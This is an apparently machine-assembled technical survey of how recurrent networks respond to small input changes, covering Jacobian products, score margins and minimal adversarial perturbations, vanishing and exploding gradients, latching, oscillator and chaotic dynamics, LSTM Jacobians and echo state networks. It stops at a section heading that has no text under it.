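# Input sensitivity of recurrent networks: Jacobian products, sequence length and adversarial robustness

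## How a change to one input element reaches the prediction

A recurrent neural network (RNN) processes a sequence, such as a sentence, an audio recording or a series of sensor readings, one element at a time. At each step it combines the new element with its hidden state, a vector that holds everything the network keeps from earlier elements, to produce the next hidden state. A sequence classifier computes its prediction from the last hidden state, such as whether a film review is favourable or whether a program is malware. RNNs date from the 1980s. Zucchet and Orvieto (2024), in *Recurrent neural networks*, treat the newer deep state-space models as a subclass of RNNs that gives up some expressive power for faster training.

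The input sensitivity of a recurrent network is the rate at which its output changes when one input element changes slightly. The network needs some sensitivity to early elements in order to use them. An attacker exploits this sensitivity by altering the input slightly to change the prediction a lot. Sequence length matters because a change to an early element passes through every later step before it affects the prediction, and each step can amplify or damp it.

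### The chain of derivatives

Ghojogh and Ghodsi (2023), in *Recurrent Neural Networks and Long Short-Term Memory Networks*, set out the basic network in equations that amount, after a change of letters, to these:

h_t = φ(W h_(t-1) + U x_t + b)

z = C h_T

Here x_t is the input element at step t, h_t is the hidden state and T is the number of steps. The matrix W acts on the previous state, U acts on the input element, and b is a constant offset. The function φ, usually tanh, acts on each coordinate separately. Tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. The readout matrix C has one row per class, and C times the last state gives the vector z of class scores. The prediction is the class with the highest score. W, U and b are the same at every step, so one network can handle sequences of any length.

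Suppose that someone adds a small vector δ to the element x_s and leaves the rest of the sequence alone. Write a_t for the sum inside φ at step t. Then a_s shifts by Uδ. The function φ multiplies each coordinate of that shift by its own slope at that point, so h_s shifts by diag(φ'(a_s)) U δ, where diag(...) stands for a matrix with the slopes on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. After step s the altered element has no further direct contact with the network, and its only trace is the shifted state. The following step multiplies this shift by W and then by a new set of slopes. The matrix that does both is the per-step Jacobian, a Jacobian being a matrix of first derivatives:

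J_t = ∂h_t/∂h_(t-1) = diag(φ'(a_t)) W

Each step from s+1 to T contributes one such factor. Together they form the Jacobian product, with the latest step on the left:

P(T,s) = J_T J_(T-1) ... J_(s+1)

The readout completes the chain:

∂z/∂x_s = C P(T,s) diag(φ'(a_s)) U

From right to left, the factors in the formula give the element's local effect on the state, carry that effect through the T − s later steps, and convert the final state into scores. For the last element, there are no later steps, so P(T,T) is the identity matrix and the sensitivity is C diag(φ'(a_T)) U. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019) use the same factorisation in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks* and point out that the number of steps affects only the middle factor.

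To compute this derivative for an attack, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, unfolded the network by replacing its loop with a row of T identical copies, to which the ordinary chain rule applies. The unfolded network resembles a deep feedforward one, and its derivative has the same form as the gradient of a convolutional network in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), an alternating product of slope matrices and weight matrices. But a feedforward network has a different weight matrix in each layer and takes in its whole input at the first layer. In a recurrent network every factor contains the same weight matrix W, so if W stretches a direction once, it may well stretch it again. The input also arrives one step at a time, so some elements have a hundred factors between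 them and the output, while others have none.

The slopes also depend on the sequence. For tanh, the slope in each coordinate is 1 minus the square of the new state, so a coordinate close to 1 or −1 passes on almost none of a change. Later input elements affect which coordinates those are, so an attacker also needs to know x_(s+1) to x_T to compute the exact derivative for x_s. Ordinary gradient attacks therefore need the complete sequence before they can start. *Dynamically Computing Adversarial Perturbations for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) treats this as their practical weakness and proposes an attack that computes each change from the current element as it arrives.

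### How large a product of matrices can be

Two common measures of a matrix's size can differ greatly. The spectral norm, which equals the largest singular value, is the largest factor by which the matrix lengthens any vector in one application. The spectral radius is the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues, the numbers λ for which the matrix multiplies some nonzero vector by λ. It determines the long-run growth rate when the same matrix is applied repeatedly.

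A recurrent system can double a perturbation in one step even if it shrinks the perturbation toward zero over many steps. For example, the matrix A with rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.5) has a spectral radius of 0.5, because both its eigenvalues are 0.5. But A turns the vector (0, 1), of length 1, into (2, 0.5), of length 2.06, and its spectral norm is 2.12. The spectral norm is still 2.03 for A², then falls to about 1 for A⁴, 0.04 for A¹⁰ and 0.00008 for A²⁰.

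The norm of a product of matrices is at most the product of their norms, even when the matrices differ. If every per-step Jacobian has norm at most 0.9, then P(T,s) has norm at most 0.9^(T−s). When the norms exceed 1, the bound can be extremely loose. For the tenth power of A, the bound is about 1,800, while the actual norm is 0.04.

The spectral radius gives no such bound when the Jacobians differ from step to step. Zucchet and Orvieto remark that the Jacobian product converges to zero when the spectral radius of the Jacobian stays below a constant smaller than 1. This is true for one fixed matrix, the case their analysis goes on to treat, but false in general. Let W have rows (0, 2) and (2, 0), and let φ be the rectifier, whose slope is 1 for positive sums and 0 for negative ones. If the inputs activate the two coordinates alternately, the Jacobians alternate between a matrix with rows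 (0, 2) and (0, 0) and one with rows (0, 0) and (2, 0). Each has spectral radius 0, but their product has an entry of 4, so every pair of steps can quadruple a change.

### Margin and the smallest successful attack

Even when the derivative is large, a change to the input alters the prediction only if the scores are close enough for the change to reverse their order. Here "margin", written m, always means the score of the predicted class minus the best score among the others, as it does in *Neural Expansion* (2026). Elsewhere in the literature, "margin" can also mean the distance from an input to the nearest point where the prediction changes, which is what an attacker would like to know. Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018) stress in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* that the two are very different, with the score gap easy to compute exactly in a deep network and the distance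 intractable.

An adversarial perturbation is a small input change chosen to alter the prediction. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) uses the term only for the smallest change that alters the prediction, and measures robustness by the size of that change.

Let g_s be the gradient of the margin with respect to x_s. It follows from the formula above, with C replaced by the difference between its row for the predicted class and its row for the runner-up. If each element x_s changes by a small δ_s, the margin changes by about the sum of the inner products g_s · δ_s. The prediction is on the point of changing when this sum reaches −m. A vector of length ε lowers the margin fastest when it points straight against the gradient, and then it lowers the margin by ε‖g_s‖, where ‖...‖ is ordinary Euclidean length. The smallest successful attack, to first order, depends on what the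 attacker may do:

- If the attacker may change only element s, the required size is m/‖g_s‖.
- If the attacker may change every element, with the same limit on each, the required limit is m/Σ‖g_s‖.
- If all the changes share one Euclidean budget, the required budget is m/√(Σ‖g_s‖²).

All three are cases of a formula that Elsayed and colleagues give for any network: the score gap divided by the dual norm of the gradient difference. The dual norm of a gradient is its largest inner product with any perturbation of size 1, measured in the attacker's norm. *High-dimensional (Group) Adversarial Training in Linear Regression* (Xie and Huo, 2024) gives the rule for inputs that come in groups, such as a sequence with one group per element. When the limit applies to the largest group perturbation, the dual norm is the sum of the lengths of the gradient's groups. When the limit applies to the Euclidean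 length of the whole perturbation, the dual norm is Euclidean too. The rule also allows a different limit for each group, which would suit a recording where some audio frames can hide more noise than others. Each ‖g_s‖ is then weighted in proportion to its own limit. Verification researchers usually treat the case with equal limits. In *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (2026), for example, every element of the sequence may move anywhere within a ball of radius ε around its original value.

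The second and third sizes are in different units. A limit of ε on each of T elements permits a total Euclidean change of ε√T, so a smaller number does not necessarily mean a less conspicuous attack. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) make the same correction for images, scaling the permitted size with the number of pixels before they compare attacks. They also explain that the effects of random noise on the score mostly cancel across coordinates, whereas an attacker chooses the sign of each change so that the effects add up. They prove that this first-order vulnerability grows as the square root of the input dimension for standard feedforward networks at initialisation, almost regardless of architecture. Their proof does not carry over to sequence length in a recurrent network, where the gradients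 at different steps can differ by many orders of magnitude.

With more than two classes, the smallest input change that alters the prediction may not lead to the class with the second-highest score. Suppose the top three scores are 5, 4 and 3. If the gap between the first and second scores has a gradient of length 0.5, closing it takes a change of size 2. If the gap between the first and third has a gradient of length 4, a change of size 0.5 is enough. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore divide the gap by the length of its gradient for every rival class and take the smallest result.

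All of this treats the network as if it were linear near the input. *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida, 2019) gives the underlying expansion, in which the new score equals the old score, plus the derivative times the perturbation, plus terms of second order and above, which become negligible only if the perturbation is small enough. In a recurrent network, a change to x_s moves every later state, which changes the slopes at those states and therefore the Jacobians from which the attacker computed the gradient. The linear estimate of the attack size can therefore be too small or too large. It is too small for a margin of 1.05 + tanh(x) at x = 0, where the slope is 1 and the estimate is 1.05, but no attack exists because tanh never falls below −1. It can also be too large, which makes a saturated network look robust to anyone who inspects only its gradients.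 For a margin of tanh(x) at x = 2, the slope is only 0.07 and the estimate is 13.6, although a change of size 2 reaches the boundary.

*Neural Expansion* keeps the error in the formula as an explicit remainder and subtracts it from the margin before dividing. This gives a true lower bound on the distance in a chosen direction as long as the remainder is smaller than the margin. The proof in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* bounds how much the gradient can vary within a ball around the input. DeepFool takes a linear step, recomputes the gradient at the new point and repeats until the label changes. On one small network for handwritten digits, its perturbations averaged 0.2 of the input's length, compared with 1.0 for a single step along the sign of the gradient. Part of that difference arises because the sign of the gradient is a poor direction when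 perturbations are measured by Euclidean length. On the image networks that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested, the first-order term dominated.

### A hundred steps with a single number

The simplest recurrent network has a single number as its state and no nonlinearity. Its update is h_t = w h_(t-1) + x_t, starting from zero. Each per-step Jacobian is w, so the derivative of the final state h_T with respect to x_s is w^(T−s). The linear formulas are exact here because the network is linear. Suppose the sequence has 100 steps and the classifier compares h_100 with a threshold of 0, so the margin is |h_100|. The lower half of the table gives the smallest successful attack for an input with a margin of 1.

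| | w = 0.9 | w = 1 | w = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of the first element | 0.00003 | 1 | 12,500 |
| Effect of the last element | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of all 100 effects | 10 | 100 | 138,000 |
| Root of the summed squares | 2.3 | 10 | 30,000 |
| Attack on the first element only | 34,000 | 1 | 0.00008 |
| Attack on the last element only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Attack on all elements, limit on each | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.000007 |
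| Attack on all elements, shared budget | 0.44 | 0.1 | 0.00003 |

Whether a longer sequence makes this classifier easier to attack depends on w and on which elements the attacker controls. For w = 0.9, an attacker who controls only the first element loses nearly all influence as the sequence grows. Length hardly affects an attacker who controls every element, because the summed effect is already 6.5 after 10 steps and never exceeds 10. An attacker who controls only the first 50 of 100 elements has very little influence, and would have to move each one by almost 20 units to match a change of 0.1 to every element. The summed effect of all elements grows in proportion to length for w = 1 and exponentially for w = 1.1. An attacker who controls only the last element has the same influence in all three networks at every length.

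Holding the margin at 1 makes the network in the third column look more vulnerable than it has to, because a network that amplifies perturbations also amplifies the ordinary signal. If the inputs are independent random numbers with variance 1, the typical size of h_100 is the root of the summed squares, consistent with Zucchet and Orvieto's expression for the average squared state. A typical margin is then about 2.3, 10 or 30,000, and the shared-budget attack has size 1 for every w. With a limit on each element, the sizes become 0.23, 0.1 and 0.22, so w = 1 is the most exposed of the three because it spreads its sensitivity evenly. To change the growing network's prediction, the last element alone would have to move by 30,000, but the first alone only by 2.4. The margin can grow this way only if the state is free to grow. With tanh, the state stays between −1 and 1 and the scores stay bounded,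 so the margin does not grow to match a large Jacobian product.

Trained networks often resemble the first column. Ismail and colleagues generated sequences of 100 steps with 100 features each. The values were random noise, except in one block of features that they raised by 1 for one class and lowered by 1 for the other. They trained an LSTM (long short-term memory, a recurrent network with gates that control what the state keeps) and mapped the size of its input gradients over time. The map showed importance only in the last few steps. When the block lay in the first 30 steps, the LSTM classified only 53.4% of sequences correctly, little better than guessing, so the map may have been accurate. When the block lay in steps 30 to 70, however, the LSTM was right 98.6% of the time, and its gradient map still had a similarity score of 0.000 with the input. It evidently used elements to which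 its local derivative gave almost no weight. Saturation would explain this, since the classes differ by two units in many features at once and a derivative describes only tiny changes. The bias towards late elements is not a fixed property of the architecture, because a different training procedure removed it from an LSTM on the same kind of data in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* (2021).

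### Input gradients and weight gradients

Training uses derivatives as well, and the same Jacobian product appears in them. The difference, as Papernot and colleagues put it, lies in what varies: training differentiates with respect to the network's parameters, while an attack leaves those alone and differentiates with respect to the input. An input element enters the computation once. The matrix W enters at every step, so a change to W alters every update, and its effects accumulate. Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012), in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, write the training gradient as a sum over steps. In the notation used here, the derivative of the scores with respect to W is the sum, over all s from 1 to T, of

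C P(T,s) × (the immediate effect of W on h_s)

where "immediate" means with h_(s-1) held fixed. Their subject is the vanishing and exploding of this gradient as an obstacle to learning, and much of what the field knows about Jacobian products comes from that problem.

In the one-number network, the weight gradient is the sum Σ w^(T−s) h_(s-1). If every input is 1 and there are 100 steps, this sum is about 100 for w = 0.9, 4,950 for w = 1 and 11 million for w = 1.1, while the summed input effects are about 10, 100 and 138,000. If every input is 0, the state stays at 0 and the weight gradient is 0, but the effect of changing x_s is still w^(T−s). At the end of training, the weight gradients of different examples may cancel and average near zero, but this doesn't limit how sensitive the prediction for any single example is to its input.

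Zucchet and Orvieto study the gap in the same linear recurrence, with |w| below 1 and an unlimited past. For uncorrelated inputs, moving w from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the typical state about 3 times larger and the typical derivative with respect to w about 31 times larger. The derivative of the state with respect to any input element never exceeds 1. One of their remedies is to express w through another parameter, so that w changes in finer steps as it approaches 1. This reduces the training gradient, but for a given w the network still computes the same function of its inputs, so it is no harder to attack. Another remedy scales the inputs down by √(1 − w²). This reduces the derivative with respect to each element and the margin by the same factor, so the three attack sizes do not change.

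## 1991 to 1994: why reliable storage makes the output insensitive to old inputs

The first analyses of the Jacobian product came from researchers whose recurrent networks failed to learn when the relevant input was far back in the sequence. In his diploma thesis at the Technical University of Munich, *Untersuchungen zu dynamischen neuronalen Netzen*, Hochreiter (1991) traced the failure to the way errors travel back through time. He noted that in a randomly chosen network an old input usually has very little influence on the current state, so the training algorithm does not detect that the input matters.

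### Hochreiter's sum over paths

Backpropagation starts from the error at an output unit and computes how much each earlier unit contributed to it. Hochreiter followed this error signal from one unit back through q steps to another. Each path between the two units contributes a product of q factors, and each factor is a weight times the slope of the activation function at a unit. The total is the sum of these products over all n^(q−1) paths, where n is the number of units in the network.

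This is the Jacobian product again, written out for one pair of units, so if the error signal vanishes, the effect of a small change to an old input vanishes too. Hochreiter stated the identity explicitly in *The Vanishing Gradient Problem During Learning Recurrent Neural Nets and Problem Solutions* (1998).

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Long Short-Term Memory*, restate the growth and decay conditions from the thesis. The largest product grows exponentially with q if the weight times the slope exceeds 1 in absolute value at every step, and shrinks exponentially if that value is below 1 at every step. The logistic function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, has a slope of at most 0.25, so every factor is below 1 as long as all weights are below 4 in absolute value. Much larger weights do not prevent this decay, because they push the units towards 0 or 1, where the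 slope falls faster than the weight grows.

These conditions apply to single paths, and the sum over all paths can behave differently. If ten logistic units have every weight equal to 2 and offsets hold them at the middle of their range, each factor is 0.5, but ten paths meet at every unit, so the total grows fivefold per step. Paths with opposite signs can also cancel. In the thesis, Hochreiter treated the signs as random and estimated the expected size of the sum. His units mostly stayed between 0.2 and 0.8, so he used an average slope of 0.22. His initial weights had an average size of 0.1. A sum of N equal terms with random signs has a typical size proportional to √N, so for n units his estimate changes by a factor of about 0.22 × 0.1 × √n per step. For 16 units that factor is 0.09, and with weights of average size 1 it would be 0.88, which still gives decay. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber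 later added a guaranteed bound based on matrix norms.

### Storing one bit against noise

Hochreiter's analysis leaves open whether a better choice of weights would avoid the decay. Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994), in *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*, proved that no choice of weights avoids it when the network stores information in one natural way. In their task, the class of a sequence depends only on its first L elements. All later elements are random noise, and the network gives its answer at the end, so it has to store one bit and keep the noise from changing it.

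They write the network as

a_t = M(a_(t-1)) + u_t

where M is a nonlinear map and u_t is the input. For the basic network of the previous section, a_t is the sum inside φ, M(a) is Wφ(a), and u_t is U x_t plus the constant offset. Because the input is simply added, the derivative of a later state with respect to u_s is the same as its derivative with respect to a_s. Whatever the theorem establishes about old states therefore holds for old inputs too.

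The storage relies on attractors. Bengio and colleagues define a hyperbolic attractor as a set X of states that M maps onto itself, where all eigenvalues of the derivative matrix M′ are below 1 in absolute value at every point of X. The basin of X contains all states that converge to X when M is applied repeatedly without input. A network with two such attractors can store a bit by putting its state into one basin or the other.

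When there is noise, a state in the right basin may not stay there. M may stretch differences in parts of the basin, so a small disturbance can grow and carry the state into the other basin. The paper therefore defines a smaller region, the reduced attracting set, as the points of the basin at which, for every l ≥ 1, the derivative of M applied l times has only eigenvalues below 1 in absolute value. It calls a network robustly latched while its state stays in this region.

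Their next theorem gives the amount of noise that a latched state can withstand. Suppose that M′ has norm below λ < 1 everywhere within a distance d of the state the network would have reached without noise. If every input is smaller than (1 − λ)d, the actual state stays within d of that noise-free state. This is because the map shrinks any distance below d to less than λd, and the input adds less than (1 − λ)d, so the new distance is again below d.

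The last step is to bound the derivative ∂a_t/∂a_0. It is a product of t Jacobian factors M′, so if each has norm below λ < 1, the product shrinks to zero at least as fast as λ^t.

Together, the two theorems show that the more noise the state withstands at each step, the less of the effect of a small change can remain later. With λ = 0.99, the state withstands a disturbance of 0.01d at every step, and up to 37% of the effect may remain after 100 steps. With λ = 0.9, it withstands 0.1d, and at most 0.003% remains after the same number of steps. With λ = 0.5, it withstands 0.5d, and less than one part in 10^30 remains.

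The argument has a gap because the definitions concern eigenvalues while the proofs use the norm of M′. As the alternating rectifier network in the previous section showed, a product of different matrices can grow even if all their eigenvalues are zero. Near a single attracting fixed point, one can always close the gap by choosing a norm in which M contracts. In general, the theorem needs the stronger assumption that M is a contraction, meaning that the norm of M′ stays below some constant less than 1. The paper also states that uncertainty grows exponentially outside the reduced attracting set. The supporting theorem shows only that some pair of nearby points moves apart in one step, and without noise any such growth inside the basin must end because every state there converges to the attractor.

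### The latching experiment

To test whether gradient descent could learn to store a bit, Bengio and colleagues used a single tanh neuron with a connection to itself:

a_t = w tanh(a_(t-1)) + h_t

If w is greater than 1, the neuron has two attractors, one positive and one negative, and the sign of its state is the stored bit. There is a critical value h* such that inputs smaller than h* never reverse the sign, however long they last. For this neuron h* equals √(w² − w) − artanh √(1 − 1/w), so one can calculate the trade-off directly:

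| | w = 1.1 | w = 1.25 | w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical input h* | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| Derivative per step at the attractor | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.17 |
| Derivative over 20 steps | 0.02 | 0.00007 | 3 × 10^−16 |

In the experiment, the training algorithm adjusted w and the first three inputs for each class. The remaining 17 inputs of each 20-step sequence were Gaussian noise, and the targets were 0.8 for one class and −0.8 for the other. Training was repeated 18 times for each combination of noise variance and initial w, and it rarely succeeded when the noise was strong or the initial w was small. The variance was then fixed at 0.2 and w at 1.25, so that only the input values were trained, and the sequence length T was increased. For large T, training hardly ever converged.

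This second result is weaker evidence for vanishing gradients than it looks. A variance of 0.2 means a standard deviation of 0.45, far above the critical input of 0.08 for w = 1.25. When the neuron is at the attractor, about one noise value in 40 is large enough to reverse its sign in a single step. If w stayed at 1.25, the neuron would often have lost the bit in a long sequence whatever inputs the algorithm had learned.

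A further set of experiments separates the two causes better. It compared six training methods on the latch problem and two harder tasks, with and without noise of at most 0.2. Simulated annealing, a random search that uses no gradients, performed well on all three but took about ten times as long as the others. Standard backpropagation and two variants that rescale its steps did worse as the time span grew. Suitable weights therefore existed, but gradient descent failed to find them. Many of the tasks were also easy enough that, as Hochreiter and Schmidhuber report, guessing weights at random solved them faster than the methods proposed in 1994.

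### Consequences for an attacker

In a latched network, the contraction that shrinks a disturbance at step 50 also shrinks the effect of a small change to the input at step 1. No choice of weights therefore lets the network suppress small disturbances after storing a bit while its output still responds to small changes in the element that set the bit. The effect of a change in the last few elements shrinks less, because few steps remain. Such a change can still move the final state, but not across the boundary if it stays within the noise limit.

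As with saturated networks in general, a vanishing derivative does not make the early inputs safe from attack. The neuron with w = 2, started at zero and given a first input of 0.5 followed by 19 inputs of zero, settles near its positive attractor, at 1.9. The derivative of the final state with respect to the first input is about 3 × 10^−13, so the linear formula from the previous section puts the smallest successful attack at about 7 trillion. But the stored bit depends on whether the first input is above or below zero, so lowering that input by just over 0.5 makes the neuron settle at the negative attractor instead.

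Close to the threshold, small changes grow instead. If the first input leaves the state near zero, the derivative per step is almost 2, so a tiny change nearly doubles at each step until the state approaches an attractor. A network can therefore be very sensitive to the early elements of an ambiguous sequence but almost insensitive to those of a clear one. How large a change an attacker needs depends on how far the original elements pushed the state past the threshold.

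### Storage that preserves small changes

The theorem assumes attractors that pull the state back from every direction. Bengio and colleagues also considered a partial case, where only some directions of the state converge. The derivative then vanishes in those directions and may survive in the rest. Hochreiter's 1998 paper examines the same trade-off using the determinant of the per-step Jacobian, which measures how much one step changes volume. He assumes that resisting noise requires a determinant of at most 1 in absolute value, notes that it is usually below 1, so information is lost, and concludes that a network should keep it at exactly 1. But the determinant is a poor measure of noise resistance, because a step that doubles lengths in one direction and halves them in another has determinant 1 and still amplifies noise in the first direction.

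Park, Ságodi and Sokół (2023), in *Persistent learning signals and working memory without continuous attractors*, reject the assumption and look for dynamics in which small changes persist indefinitely. One known candidate is the continuous attractor, a line or ring of resting states. A shift along the line persists, while a shift away from it dies out. But almost any small change to the weights destroys the line.

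Their alternative is a stable limit cycle, a closed loop that the state keeps moving around and that nearby states converge to. A push away from the loop fades, but a push along it permanently shifts the phase, leaving the network slightly ahead or behind. This shift lasts because the state's velocity along the loop is a solution of the equation that governs small perturbations. The velocity repeats with each cycle, so a perturbation in that direction neither grows nor decays in the long run. Several independent oscillators preserve several phases, at most one for every two neurons. If their periods have no common multiple, the combined motion never repeats and is called quasi-periodic.

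Park and colleagues tested this idea by initializing ordinary tanh networks and gated networks as collections of oscillators. Only the networks initialized this way reliably learned to copy symbols after a long delay and to classify images read as sequences. After training, many no longer oscillated. The results therefore show that oscillation helps a network learn long dependencies, but they do not establish how sensitive the trained classifier is to old inputs.

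The robustness claimed for oscillators is robustness to changes in the weights, and it does not cover noise in the state, including noise that enters with the input. An oscillator that retains a small useful phase shift also retains every small accidental one. If each step shifts the phase by an independent random amount of typical size σ, the typical error after T steps is σ√T. An attacker who can push the phase in the same direction by ε at every step moves it by εT. The same attack moves the state of a contracting network by at most ε/(1 − λ). With ε = 0.01, λ = 0.9 and 100 steps, the oscillator's phase moves by 1 and the contracting network's state by at most 0.1.

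The phase is also difficult to read. To recognise a shift, the network has to know what the phase would have been without it, for instance from a second oscillator, and the comparison drifts if the two periods differ slightly. Quasi-periodic dynamics therefore show that the derivative does not have to vanish, but the trade-off remains, because noise accumulates in the same directions in which small changes survive. The analysis also assumes weak input, whereas the elements of a sequence may drive a classifier strongly at every step.

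### Chaotic networks

The 1994 paper left chaotic attractors as an open case. Mikhaeil, Monfared and Durstewitz (2021), in *On the difficulty of learning chaotic dynamics with RNNs*, settled it for standard, gated and piecewise-linear recurrent networks. Their theorems sort networks by long-run behaviour:

- If the state converges to a stable fixed point or a cycle of finitely many points, the Jacobian product vanishes exponentially.
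- If the motion is quasi-periodic, the product may grow or shrink, but not exponentially.
- If the attractor is chaotic, the product grows exponentially for almost every starting state in the basin, and the training gradient diverges.

The first result does not contradict Park and colleagues. A shifted state can settle into a neighbouring phase on a continuous loop, but a cycle of finitely many points has no neighbouring phases, so the state returns to the original points.

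Chaos requires a positive Lyapunov exponent, which is the average exponential rate at which a small difference grows. The chaotic result for the Jacobian product follows almost directly from this definition, but the theorem on training gradients needs a longer proof. The paper's example uses temperature readings from a weather station in Jena, Germany. Their exponent is about 0.017 per step, so a small difference doubles roughly every 41 steps. Over 1,000 steps it would grow by a factor of about 24 million, if it started small enough not to reach the limits of the attractor first.

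Some tasks require this sensitivity. *Generalized Teacher Forcing for Learning Chaotic Dynamics* (2023) points out that a network must itself be chaotic to reproduce a chaotic system. Mikhaeil and colleagues therefore changed the training, resetting the state at regular intervals to a value computed from the data, which cuts the Jacobian product into shorter pieces. An LSTM trained on the Lorenz system, a standard chaotic example, reproduced it well with a reset every 30 steps, but poorly with one every 5 or every 200. Gradient clipping, which caps the size of each weight update, worked much worse. The resets stop when training ends, so the trained network still amplifies small changes to its state.

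## 1997 to 2013: gates, norm conditions and temporary growth

In 1997 Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced the LSTM, a network designed to address vanishing gradients. It contains linear units called cells, each with a connection to itself whose weight, as Pascanu and colleagues note, is fixed at 1. A small change to a cell's content neither grows nor shrinks along that connection. In 2000 Gers, Schmidhuber and Cummins replaced the fixed 1 with a forget gate, a learned factor between 0 and 1 that lets a cell discard its content.

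### The LSTM cell and its Jacobian

The modern cell, as Magri, Novoa and Özalp (2026), in *Prediction of chaotic dynamics from data*, set it out, follows equations that amount to these:

f_t = σ(W_f h_(t-1) + U_f x_t + b_f)

i_t = σ(W_i h_(t-1) + U_i x_t + b_i)

o_t = σ(W_o h_(t-1) + U_o x_t + b_o)

v_t = tanh(W_v h_(t-1) + U_v x_t + b_v)

c_t = f_t ⊙ c_(t-1) + i_t ⊙ v_t

h_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t)

Here σ is the logistic function and ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. The forget gate f_t sets how much of the old content c_(t-1) stays, the input gate i_t sets how much of the candidate v_t enters, and the output gate o_t sets how much of the content reaches h_t. The next step needs both c_t and h_t, so the hidden state, in the sense used so far, is the pair (c_t, h_t), although the LSTM literature usually uses that name only for h_t.

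The per-step Jacobian has four blocks:

∂c_t/∂c_(t-1) = diag(f_t)

∂c_t/∂h_(t-1) = K_t

∂h_t/∂c_(t-1) = S_t diag(f_t)

∂h_t/∂h_(t-1) = S_t K_t + diag(tanh(c_t) ⊙ o_t ⊙ (1 − o_t)) W_o

In these, S_t = diag(o_t ⊙ (1 − tanh²(c_t))) carries a change from the content to h_t, and K_t collects the three ways in which h_(t-1) affects the content:

K_t = diag(c_(t-1) ⊙ f_t ⊙ (1 − f_t)) W_f + diag(v_t ⊙ i_t ⊙ (1 − i_t)) W_i + diag(i_t ⊙ (1 − v_t²)) W_v

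Magri and colleagues give the same blocks, but they mistakenly omit W_o from the last one and write c_t instead of c_(t-1) in the forget term.

The first block is the direct path, on which a change to a cell's content is multiplied only by the forget gates of later steps. After 500 steps, 0.0066 of the change remains if every gate is 0.99, and about 10^−23 remains if every gate is 0.9. Keeping half of it for 500 steps requires a gate that stays near 0.9986, which takes an input of about 6.6 to the logistic function. Because no gate exceeds 1, the direct path alone never amplifies the change.

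The other terms can amplify changes because they contain weight matrices, whose norms can be any size. Suppose a single cell has constant gates, f = 0.9 and i = o = 0.5, and the candidate v_t = tanh(2h_(t-1)). When the content is near 0, the direct path multiplies a change by 0.9 and the indirect path, through h and the candidate, adds 0.5 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.5, so the change grows by a factor of 1.4 per step. The content eventually settles near 3.8 or −3.8, where tanh is almost flat. The indirect path then adds only 0.0004, and changes shrink by a factor of about 0.9 per step. This cell stores a bit much as the latching neuron of 1994 did. If the candidate's weight were −2, the indirect path would subtract 0.5 near zero, leaving a factor of 0.4.

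The forget term in K_t, by contrast, is proportional to the content itself. Suppose a cell has a content of 50 and its forget gate is at 0.5. Raising the sum inside the gate by 0.1 changes the content by about 1.25. An input element enters the forget gate in the same way, through U_f instead of W_f, so a late element can alter what the network keeps from all the earlier ones.

Variants of the cell move terms between these paths. *A Survey of Recursive and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Liu, Xu and Song, 2025) describes a version in which the forget and input gates also take c_(t-1) as input, so even the first block contains more than the forget gate. The survey also covers the gated recurrent unit, a simpler design that has no separate cell and whose direct path multiplies the old state by 1 minus an update gate. Pascanu and colleagues remark that the LSTM addresses vanishing gradients but does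 not explicitly deal with exploding ones, which agrees with the Jacobian above.

### Echo states

Jaeger (2001), in *The “echo state” approach to analysing and training recurrent neural networks*, avoided the training problem by leaving the recurrent weights untrained. An echo state network has a large random recurrent part, called the reservoir, and training fits only the readout, by linear regression. This works only if the network's state depends on the inputs and not on its initial state.

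Jaeger called this the echo state property. It requires that every infinitely long input history drawn from a fixed, bounded set of admissible inputs determine the current state uniquely. Equivalently, any two starting states that receive the same k inputs end up within a distance δ_k of each other, where the sequence δ_k shrinks to zero as k grows and is the same for all inputs. Jaeger's original wording allowed a different sequence δ_k for each input sequence, which is too weak, and he corrected it in 2010 after Tobias Strauss pointed out the error.

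The echo state property limits an attacker in a way that a vanishing derivative does not. Jaeger proves that the current state can be known to any given precision from a limited number of recent inputs, if those are known precisely enough, whatever admissible values the earlier inputs took. Even a large change to an old input therefore fades, whereas in a latched network a large change to the first input can permanently reverse the stored bit. A latched network that admits zero input lacks the echo state property, since two starting states can settle at different attractors under the same inputs. However, the property does not determine how fast the network forgets, and it barely constrains how strongly the state reacts to recent inputs.

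Jaeger's sufficient condition for tanh networks is that the spectral norm Λ of W is below 1. If two states h and h′ receive the same input, the distance between the next states is at most ‖Wh − Wh′‖, because tanh never increases the distance between two numbers. This bound is at most Λ‖h − h′‖, so the distance shrinks to at most Λ times its previous value at every step, whatever the input.

Jaeger also gave a condition that rules out the echo state property. If the spectral radius of W exceeds 1 and zero input is admissible, the zero state is unstable, and a second history of states is compatible with an input of zeros. The gap between the two conditions is wide. For a large matrix of independent random entries, the spectral norm is about twice the spectral radius. Jaeger's example reservoir of 100 units, with 95% of its weights set to 0 and the rest to 0.4 or −0.4, had a spectral radius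 of about 0.88, so its norm was probably well above 1. He reported that every standard network he had tried with a spectral radius below 1 had echo states, and he recommended keeping the radius below 1 as a convenient heuristic.

### Errors in the spectral-radius rule

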